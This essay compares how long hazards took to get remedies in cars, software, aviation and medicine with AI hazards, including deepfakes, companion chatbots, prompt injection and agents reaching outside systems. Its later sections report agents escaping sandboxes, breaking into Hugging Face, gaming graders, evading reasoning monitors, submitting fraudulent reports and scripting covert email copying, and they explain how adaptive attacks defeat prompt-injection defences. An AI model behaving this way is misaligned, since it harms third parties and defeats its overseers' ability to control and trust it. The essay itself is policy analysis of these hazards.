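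The rows cover different stages, so only the large differences between them are meaningful. The patch figure excludes the years in which a flaw may have gone unnoticed and the organisations that never finished patching. The airbag figure ends when airbags became mandatory, at which point many older cars still had none.

Another measure of pace would change the numbers but not their order. If each leading model stayed in the lead for a year, as GPT-4 did, the ratio for airbags would be 29. Measured in METR's doubling times, it would be between 54 and 119.

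Changes of lead also give little indication of how much better the new model is. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. At that rate, the top score would rise by less than two points during a 43-day patching delay. Over a delay as long as the one in the Autopilot case, it would rise by about 39 points, nearly five times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

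### When a high ratio matters

Carmakers also released new models every year, so the airbag delay spanned 29 model years. The delay led to many deaths, but the research stayed valid because neither the human body nor the physics of a crash had changed. De Haven's 1942 findings were still true in 1998, and General Motors' 1969 test with a child-sized dummy still applied to the airbags of 1990.

Suppose that each new leading model has a chance q of changing the hazard so much that the planned remedy no longer works. If the chance is the same every time and the releases are independent, the chance that the remedy still works when it arrives is (1 − q)ᴿ:

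| Chance that one release defeats the remedy | Patch (R about 1) | Autopilot recall (R = 20) | Airbags (R = 216) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99% | 82% | 11% |
| 10% | 90% | 12% | Almost 0% |

For crash protection, q was close to zero, so a ratio of 216 did not harm the remedy itself. A quick remedy works even if q is fairly high. Whether a slow one works depends almost entirely on q, which nobody seems to have measured for AI.

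Some releases have weakened existing safeguards. In an account of its tests that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that users could get round GPT-6.2 Astra's restrictions more easily than its predecessor's, and that it had to adjust which requests the new model refuses. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that check its written reasoning for misbehaviour. Its predecessor had come out only about eleven weeks earlier. However, the two models performed similarly on most of OpenAI's tests of whether they behave as intended, so most of what the company had learned probably still applied.

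New models can also make known software flaws more dangerous. Epoch's researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes to work out how to attack the unpatched browser, and it broke into six recent versions for about $1,000 each. The attacks ran in an offline test, and the researchers couldn't repeat the result with Google's Chrome. Still, attackers used to need scarce skills to do this, so waiting a few weeks to install a patch is now riskier.

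Some remedies still work after new releases, or arrive with them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a very hard task will attack targets it has no permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The new release was the remedy, and it came within about two months of the break-in. But OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and a model can pass a test based on one incident and still fail in a different way.

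Countermeasures outside the model last longest. A patch closes a flaw whichever model the attacker uses, and a program that has no access to patients' records can't leak them, however capable it is.

### Does adoption set the pace instead?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think release dates are the wrong measure of AI's pace. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can proceed. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised their work around it.

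Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is one of the things that slow the adoption of AI. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool that hospitals adopted to detect sepsis missed two-thirds of cases. Its makers had tested it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which made it look much better than it was.

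If they are right, people have far longer to find a remedy than the ratio implies, because a model that few people rely on can do little damage. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the opposite view. He wrote that the speed of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces.

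Narayanan and Kapoor's figures on use come from 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown quickly since then. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Zvi's *AI #190* puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $67 billion a year. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that in autumn 2025 the company had projected $20 billion to $26 billion for 2026. Prices for a given level of performance have been falling, so use has probably grown faster than revenue.

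None of this shows that hospitals or courts have handed important decisions to AI. Much of the revenue could come from programmers, who can check the results and undo mistakes. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!, May 2026) argued that a record test result would not by itself persuade companies to let AI work unsupervised. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the same.

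Their argument is strongest for hazards that grow with the number of users, such as a medical tool that misses illness, and much weaker when one user is enough to cause harm. An attacker who copied Epoch's Firefox experiment wouldn't need to wait for anyone else to adopt the model, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any customers being involved. In June 2026, about two months after Anthropic gave selected companies early use of Claude Mythos, 21 large organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model's release.

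Finding flaws does not necessarily lead to harm, though. According to Stewart, Epoch also found in the autumn that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that new abilities take time to affect people's lives, although the data cover only a few months.

### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the gap between fast-moving technology and slow-moving law the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University who helped popularise the term, describes two causes. Legislators write laws for the technology they know, so the laws fit badly once it changes. Legislatures, regulators and courts have also become slower at updating them.

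American car safety regulation is an example of the slowdown. In 1966 Congress gave the government less than five months to issue its first standards for new cars, whereas NHTSA took ten years to finish the side-impact test for child seats that Congress ordered in 2012. The comparison is a little unfair, because the early standards mostly covered devices that manufacturers already knew how to build.

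But the 1966 law largely avoided going out of date, because it based its standards on test performance. One standard on protecting occupants could therefore cover belts, airbags and devices not yet invented.

This approach is harder for AI because the tests go out of date. METR published a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and its progress report for February (METR, 2026) described the set as already nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of the tasks. If a regulator had proposed a rule based on those tasks and allowed the usual 60 days for comments, the test would have been close to useless for the newest models before the comment period ended. Experts who summarise the evidence for governments also struggle to keep up. Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl explained in Transformer in 2025 that they had updated their International AI Safety Report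 early because AI was advancing too fast for an annual report.

Rules that limit what a system can do to the outside world are less exposed to this problem. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading apparently helped cause a sudden collapse in share prices, regulators brought in new circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too far, regardless of which program is trading.

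## How long have AI hazards taken to get countermeasures?

AI hazards go through the same five stages as hazards in cars and aircraft, though not always in order. The table shows the stages for four AI hazards: sexual deepfakes of real people, companion chatbots used by minors, prompt injection, and AI agents that accessed outside computer systems without permission. In a prompt injection, text that an AI system reads while working overrides its instructions. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

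| Stage | Sexual deepfakes | Companion chatbots and minors | Prompt injection | Agents in outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | By June 2019 | February 2023 | 2022 | By December 2025 |
| Evidence | 2019 | Incomplete | 2022 | August 2026 |
| Remedy | Partial | Partial, from late 2025 | No general remedy | Partial, from October 2026 |
| Mandate | May 2025 (US), December 2026 (EU) | January 2026 (California) | None | None, but a voluntary accord in September 2026 |
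| Uptake | Not measured | Not measured | Not begun | Not measured |
| Time so far | 7½ years | Nearly 4 years | Over 4 years | 1 year |

The times in the last row are minimums, because nobody has shown that most exposed people are protected from any of the four.

### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a picture, recording or video that AI has made or altered so that a real person seems to do or say something they didn't. By the end of 2017, people were putting women's faces into pornographic videos. In June 2019 an app called DeepNude went on sale that could make a fake nude image from just a photograph of a clothed woman. Its maker withdrew it within days, after press reports, but copies kept circulating. The same year, the company Deeptrace counted about 14,700 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. The hazard was therefore recognised and documented within about two years.

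Virginia extended its law on intimate images to faked ones in July 2019. Such laws punish the person who shares an image, if the police can identify them, but they don't get the image taken down. Federal law protected websites from most liability for what their users posted, so Congress had to create a separate duty to remove images. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024 (*TAKE IT DOWN Act*, Kris Yotam's wiki). Congress passed it on 28 April 2025 and the President signed it on 19 May (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). The criminal penalties applied at once, but platforms had another year to set up a system for removing images. Their duty to remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's notice took effect on 19 May 2026 (National Law Review, 2026), nearly seven years after DeepNude went on sale. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency,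 enforces it.

Congress passed no comparable measure in the five years before the bill was introduced, then took eleven months to make it law.

In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted large numbers of sexualised images of real women on X. The company restricted the image feature that month. Legislators then added a ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in an amendment that came into force in July. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems in the EU without adequate safeguards against making non-consensual sexualised images (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

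Like a seat belt, the American removal duty protects only people who take action. A victim has to find the image and report it, and others may copy it in the meantime. Civil-liberties groups warned that the 48-hour limit would push platforms to remove lawful pictures rather than check each complaint. The European ban depends less on victims, but it will do little about programs that people already have on their own computers.

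### Companion chatbots and minors

Companion chatbots imitate a friend or partner. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika, one of the best-known, to stop using Italians' data, partly because it had no proper age check. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company in October 2024. The company announced new safety measures the same day and introduced a separate model for teenagers that December.

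Character.AI did not announce until 29 October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. OpenAI had introduced parental controls a month earlier, after the parents of a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 sued the company. A California law on companion chatbots, signed on 13 October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

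The evidence is harder to gather than it was for seat belts. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, 72% of US teenagers said they had used an AI companion. Even if the chatbots did no harm, about 72% of the teenagers who die by suicide would have used one. Lawsuits can show what a chatbot wrote to one child, but measuring how much the chatbots raise the risk would require comparing many similar children, and the companies hold the conversation records needed to do that.

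Lawmakers and companies reasonably acted before anyone had done that work, because the measures cost little and children's lives are at stake. But both sets of measures depend on knowing who is a minor. A child who gives a false age avoids the California reminders unless the operator finds out they are a minor, and can get round a company's limit if its age check is weak. On the day he signed the law, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from many chatbots.

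### Prompt injection

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. If an assistant is summarising a web page that contains instructions to do something else, it may obey them, even though its user never saw them. Researchers could demonstrate the problem as soon as they noticed it, so recognition and evidence took months at most. The delay since then has been at the remedy stage.

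Programmers largely solved a similar problem with databases by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which parts to obey. Companies train models to give priority to their developers' instructions, filter suspicious text, and ask the user to confirm risky actions. These measures reduce successful attacks but don't end them. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences.

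A defence that works 99% of the time would be excellent in road safety, but it is much weaker against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance per attempt is cut to 0.1%, the attacker still has about a 10% chance over 100 attempts. In practice, a defender may notice repeated attempts and block them, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

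Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully preventable, and advised organisations to limit the damage it can do. A company could, for instance, prevent an assistant that reads strangers' emails from sending money. This is a countermeasure, but it removes some of the abilities people want from an agent.

### Agents that reached outside systems

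Researchers had seen agents exceed their instructions before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model reported in December 2025 that its agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* began as a collection for a report on February and March 2026 and now lists 44 cases in which agents clearly went against a user's intentions. The agent overstepped and acted deceptively in 25 of them.

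The dates of the Hugging Face case come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a shared message board and the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then repairs the affected service |
| 8 July | Agents have regained internet access and rebuilt the message board |
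| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the break-in to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI's staff applied a fix before the company had recognised the hazard. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although colleagues had seen agents using it six weeks earlier. They repaired one service and restarted the tests, and the agents were back online within three days.

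Hugging Face also noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and found that an autonomous agent system had carried it out from beginning to end. OpenAI's alert came at least three days later, after its agents had begun breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems.

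The evidence stage was fast. By 26 August OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and METR and the research group Redwood had published 91 pages of their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the missed warning in May.

OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and as they kept working some tried riskier strategies. OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common during an earlier training run and that training had reinforced it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's explanation that when a scoring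 program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. A company can block a network connection in days, but changing what models learn from training takes longer and is harder to verify.

### Pauses and a second escape

OpenAI had already paused internal access to a long-running model after it behaved in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company then wrote new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access. The company published this account on 20 July, the day it traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents.

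On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI was also tightening permissions and network access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It started the paused run on 28 August.

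Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents, in which models under test had internet access by mistake. On 31 August it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists a comparable case in May at a third developer, Google.

The problem recurred at OpenAI on 20 September, when a model in training used a wrong setting to get online. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached another company's chatbot. After July, OpenAI had reduced the number of internet connections but kept some for tasks such as logging. It later had AI agents look for weaknesses, and they found some in almost every service that still had limited access.

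OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after agents probed US government sites. It promised to resume only when confident of additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* (2026) describes an 11-day pause ending on that date, so NDTV is probably mistaken in dating the agents' escape to 2 September. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its permissions in internal tests. The model's successor came out in November.

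Training without internet access is a stronger measure than the July repair, but the burden may discourage other companies. OpenAI had to build a large store of saved web pages for its models to use. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who doubted that the safety gain would justify the burden for a company acting alone. Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, but it considers complex web research hard to imitate offline. The measure does not help customers, whose agents need the internet.

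### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It came as industry leaders were calling for slower development. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on AI risk. No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it morally binding. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves.

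The carmakers' 2016 pledge on automatic braking shows that a voluntary promise can work when outsiders can check it, in this case by counting the new cars that had the brakes. Nobody outside an AI company can count the agents that exceed their permissions, so the accord depends on how much the auditors see and whether they publish it.

The companies don't yet report such incidents consistently. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that the field had no clear standard for reporting misconduct by models and said it was writing a framework. By mid-October its public list held 19 incidents, most of which had happened in May or June and were discovered or disclosed months later. In one case, a model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June and OpenAI found out in September. That delay of at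 least 67 days was about six times as long as the September pause. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The latest incident on that list dates from 6 October, five days after training resumed, when a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. On 18 November the company disclosed another, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injection. If so, a partial remedy for one of the four hazards contributed to another.

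The Hindustan Times also cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a peak of 10.5 in March. The news from Hugging Face may have led people to report more incidents, so the small rise does not prove that agents were behaving worse.

### Company fixes and binding rules

Companies can act far faster than legislators, but they don't always do so:

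| Measure | Period measured | Length | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first repair | 5 to 8 July 2026 | 3 days | Agents were back online by 8 July |
| OpenAI's training without internet access | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | 11 days | A model committed a different kind of misconduct on 6 October |
| Character.AI's limit for minors | Death in February 2024 to November 2025 | 21 months | Its effect depends on age checks |
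| California's chatbot law | The same death to January 2026 | 22 months | Its effect depends partly on knowing users' ages |
| US duty to remove intimate images | June 2019 to May 2026 | Nearly 7 years | Nobody has published a measure of compliance |
| EU ban on "nudification" tools | June 2019 to December 2026 | 7½ years | Officials are still taking comments on draft guidelines |

OpenAI moved within days when its agents were attacking its own systems as well as other people's. Character.AI took nearly as long as California to protect minors, perhaps because the fix meant turning away users. Incentives therefore explain part of the difference between companies and legislators. The countermeasures in the table also protect different people, since OpenAI's covers its own training runs while the EU ban applies to every provider selling in the EU.

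These AI laws were quick by the standards of car safety. California's chatbot law took less than a year from bill to effect, while NHTSA needed more than six years for a rule on odometer records. The AI laws were faster partly because legislators didn't design a performance test first. The EU requires "adequate" safeguards, and the Commission will accept comments until 8 January 2027 on guidelines explaining how the ban applies. Companies will have to wait for those guidelines or a court ruling to know whether their safeguards are good enough.

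Three of the hazards came back after a fix. Agents regained internet access in July and again in September, new attacks defeated published defences against prompt injection, and copies of DeepNude kept circulating after the original was withdrawn. It is too early to tell whether the measures on companion chatbots have worked.

Four cases are too few to give a typical delay, and well-known cases like these leave out the hazards that companies fixed quickly. None of the four delays has ended, so the survival curves researchers use for unpatched software would not give a median either.

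## What would it take to shorten the delay?

Shortening one stage of a delay can save no more than the length of that stage. Airbags took 29 years to go from the first federal notice to a requirement in all new cars and light trucks, and the last 6½ of those years were lead time for manufacturers. Without any lead time, the process would still have taken 22½ years. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Removing a stage that takes up a share f of the total time makes the whole process 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Lead time was 22% of the airbag delay, so removing it would have made the process only about 1.3 times as fast.

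The best opportunity to shorten the delay was between 1971 and 1984, when lobbying, lawsuits and changes of government kept postponing the requirement. If Congress had passed its 1991 law in 1974, when General Motors already had airbags on sale, the requirement would have taken effect about 17 years sooner with the same lead time. The stages also affect one another. NHTSA's first deadline, two and a half years away, helped provoke the objections that took up the next two years.

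### Hearing about the hazard sooner

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA jet approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United learned of it through an internal reporting scheme and warned its own pilots, but had no regular way to warn other airlines.

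The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots didn't want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA's staff remove the names, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Aviation workers have since sent in more than two million reports. These can't be used to calculate how often near misses happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported. The time saved is also hard to measure, because nobody knows when a prevented crash would have happened.

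AI laws rely on deadlines instead:

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incidents with advanced models | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 if somebody has died |

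These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't make it notice sooner. A 72-hour rule would not have shortened the 67 days or more that OpenAI took to discover that its model had used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Near misses may also fall outside the laws. Most of California's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, although one covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. The message board that OpenAI's staff saw agents using in May had hurt nobody. A scheme like NASA's would have given those staff somewhere to report it, and other companies a chance to look for the same thing.

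### Getting evidence sooner

Investigators can save time by measuring something that happens sooner or more often than the harm itself, as they do in crash tests. But that substitute can improve while the harm gets worse. In the 1980s American doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but after about ten months 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the placebo.

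Doctors had prescribed these drugs for years before anyone ran that trial. Safety tests of AI models also measure a substitute for real harm, and a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better in the test than with customers.

Pooling data shortens the wait without using a substitute measure. Ten car makers with equal fleets could reach a required mileage in a tenth of the time one would need alone, if their cars were similar enough to count together. In a partnership with NHTSA, eight manufacturers gave data on 47 million vehicles to an independent organisation, which matched it with police crash reports. The 2022 results showed that automatic braking combined with a collision warning roughly halved crashes in which a car hit the one in front. The manufacturers agreed to share the data partly because the results didn't identify them, so buyers couldn't tell which company's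 brakes performed worst.

### Doing the work before the need

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months later. Much of the work had been done before the pandemic. Researchers had studied the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and by 2017 they knew how to keep the spike protein, which sits on the virus's surface, in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. The American company Moderna could therefore design a vaccine within days and inject its first volunteer on 16 March.

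Governments paid for the later stages to overlap. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, committed more than $10 billion, partly to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. If a vaccine had failed, those doses would have been thrown away.

The epidemic also made it faster to gather evidence. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial, of about 43,000 people, in late July. By mid-November 170 of them had caught Covid-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, which gives an efficacy of 95%. If infections had been ten times rarer, the trial would have needed roughly ten times as many people, or ten times as long, to reach 170 cases.

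The fast trial left rare side effects to be discovered later. With about 22,000 people vaccinated, it could rule out only side effects more common than about one in 7,000. In April 2021 American regulators paused use of a different vaccine, made by Johnson & Johnson, after six cases of an unusual blood clot among 6.8 million doses. No trial of practical size would have found that risk.

### Temporary orders, triggers and expiry dates

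A regulator can act more quickly if its order is temporary. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor led the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. China grounded the model on 11 March, European regulators on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA let it fly again about 20 months later, on 18 November 2020, after Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors instead of relying on one.

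The response looks slower when measured from the first crash. In November 2018 the FAA told airlines how pilots should counter the fault. In December its analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came 132 days after the first.

Courts sometimes block the use of emergency powers. The American workplace-safety regulator may issue an emergency standard that takes effect at once if workers face "grave danger", but it is supposed to replace it with an ordinary rule within six months. It issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and judges blocked all or part of five. The power was meant to let the regulator act with less evidence, but to win in court it needed much of the usual evidence to show how grave the danger was.

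Legislators and regulators can also agree on a rule in advance and let a measurement bring it into force. Dole's 1984 airbag bargain worked in reverse, because the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws. Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* reports that she offered this to placate the rule's opponents. The wording of such a trigger matters because, without the minimum criteria that Dole's rule set for state laws, a law as weak as Missouri's would have counted towards ending the airbag requirement. According to The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site, Missouri's belt law carried a $5 penalty and did not let police stop a car for a belt violation.

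It also matters who decides whether a risk threshold has been reached, because a pledge to pause saves little time if the company bound by it can take as long as it likes to decide. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. After the Hugging Face break-in, several outside experts thought its models might have reached that level, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but OpenAI had not confirmed it.

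Expiry dates make a hurried rule easier to accept, because legislators must vote again to keep it. They often renew it without much review. Congress set several of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then renewed them repeatedly until 2020. For safety equipment, an expiry date may also give manufacturers a reason to hold out. Many fought the airbag requirement because they believed they could beat it, and a rule due to lapse would have encouraged them.

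### Protecting people who do nothing

Uptake is fastest when a countermeasure protects people without their having to do anything, as Haddon argued in the 1960s and Chrome's automatic updates later showed. In late September and early October 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after somebody put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller. On 5 October its maker, Johnson & Johnson, recalled about 31 million bottles, which cost it more than $100 million. On 5 November the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator, ordered manufacturers to put most non-prescription medicines in packages that show signs of tampering. The order applied to new stock from February 1983, and shops had until February 1984 to clear the old.

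Buyers only had to learn to reject a broken seal. Bottles of painkillers also sell within months, so the whole stock changed in little more than a year, whereas a car stays on the road for decades.

The seals did not fully solve the problem. After a woman in New York State died from cyanide in a Tylenol capsule in 1986, the company stopped selling capsules without a prescription and replaced them with solid tablets, which are harder to poison. Nobody can say how many deaths the seals have prevented, because such poisonings were very rare even before 1982.

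### Why those three cases were fast

| Case | Start of the clock | First protection | Lasting remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol | 30 September 1982, when officials linked the deaths to the capsules | Recall after 5 days | Sealed packages after 4 months |
| Covid-19 | 11 January 2020 | Lockdowns and distancing after about 2 months in most Western countries | Vaccine after 11 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 10 March 2019 | Grounding after 1 to 3 days | Revised aircraft after 20 months |

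In all three cases the first measure kept people away from the hazard, which officials could do before they fully understood it or had a remedy. They could do this because travellers could take another aircraft and patients could buy another painkiller. Regulators could not have taken every car without airbags off the road, because drivers had no similar substitute.

The first measures were also extremely expensive, and much of the cost fell on those who could end it. Boeing lost billions of dollars while its aircraft stood idle, so it had every reason to finish the repair. Car makers lost nothing while the airbag requirement was on hold. That delay harmed the people who died in crashes, and they had no influence over the timetable.

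Few people had to agree, and most of what they needed already existed. Drug makers knew how to seal a bottle, and many wanted a single federal rule because cities and states had begun to pass their own.

I think the losses from waiting mattered most, though three cases chosen for their speed can't establish that. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 fits the pattern, because every day without training cost the company money.

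### Acting before the evidence exists

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The International AI Safety Report describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary if they act early, but may be unprepared when the harm arrives if they wait for proof.

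Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can correct. Suppose a hazard, if real, does $100 million of harm a month, and a measure costing $10 million a month would prevent all of it. Investigators will know in six months whether the hazard is real. If the government can drop the measure at that point, acting now risks wasting $60 million to gain $540 million, the harm prevented minus the measure's cost. That is worth doing if the chance that the hazard is real exceeds 10%. If the government must keep the measure for ten years, a mistake costs $1.2 billion, and the chance must exceed 69%.

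Ricardo Martinez, a former emergency doctor, ran NHTSA when it was dealing with the airbag deaths of the 1990s. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) describes how he applied triage, in which doctors treat the most serious injuries first without waiting for each patient's full history. This approach works best when the first measure doesn't rule out a better one later. The 1974 ignition interlock did, because NHTSA lost its power to require longer warning sounds, as well as interlocks, in the backlash.

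The best argument against haste is that a remedy can harm people whom the hazard would never have harmed. In 1976 American officials feared an epidemic of swine flu after an outbreak at an army base killed one soldier. They vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all. Airbags killed children in minor crashes, and CrowdStrike's urgent update disabled more computers than the WannaCry attack. In each case, wide use multiplied the countermeasure's harm before anyone could stop it.

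The swine flu case is a weaker argument against preparing a countermeasure than against using one. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg argued in their 1978 review of the programme that the government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited for the flu to spread before injecting anyone. Vaccination would have started somewhat later if the epidemic had come, but since it never did, the vaccine would not have paralysed anyone.

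Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about AI in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, and they prefer to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. The Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* compares AI with nuclear weapons. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It has been possible only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make, whereas software needs no equally scarce ingredient.

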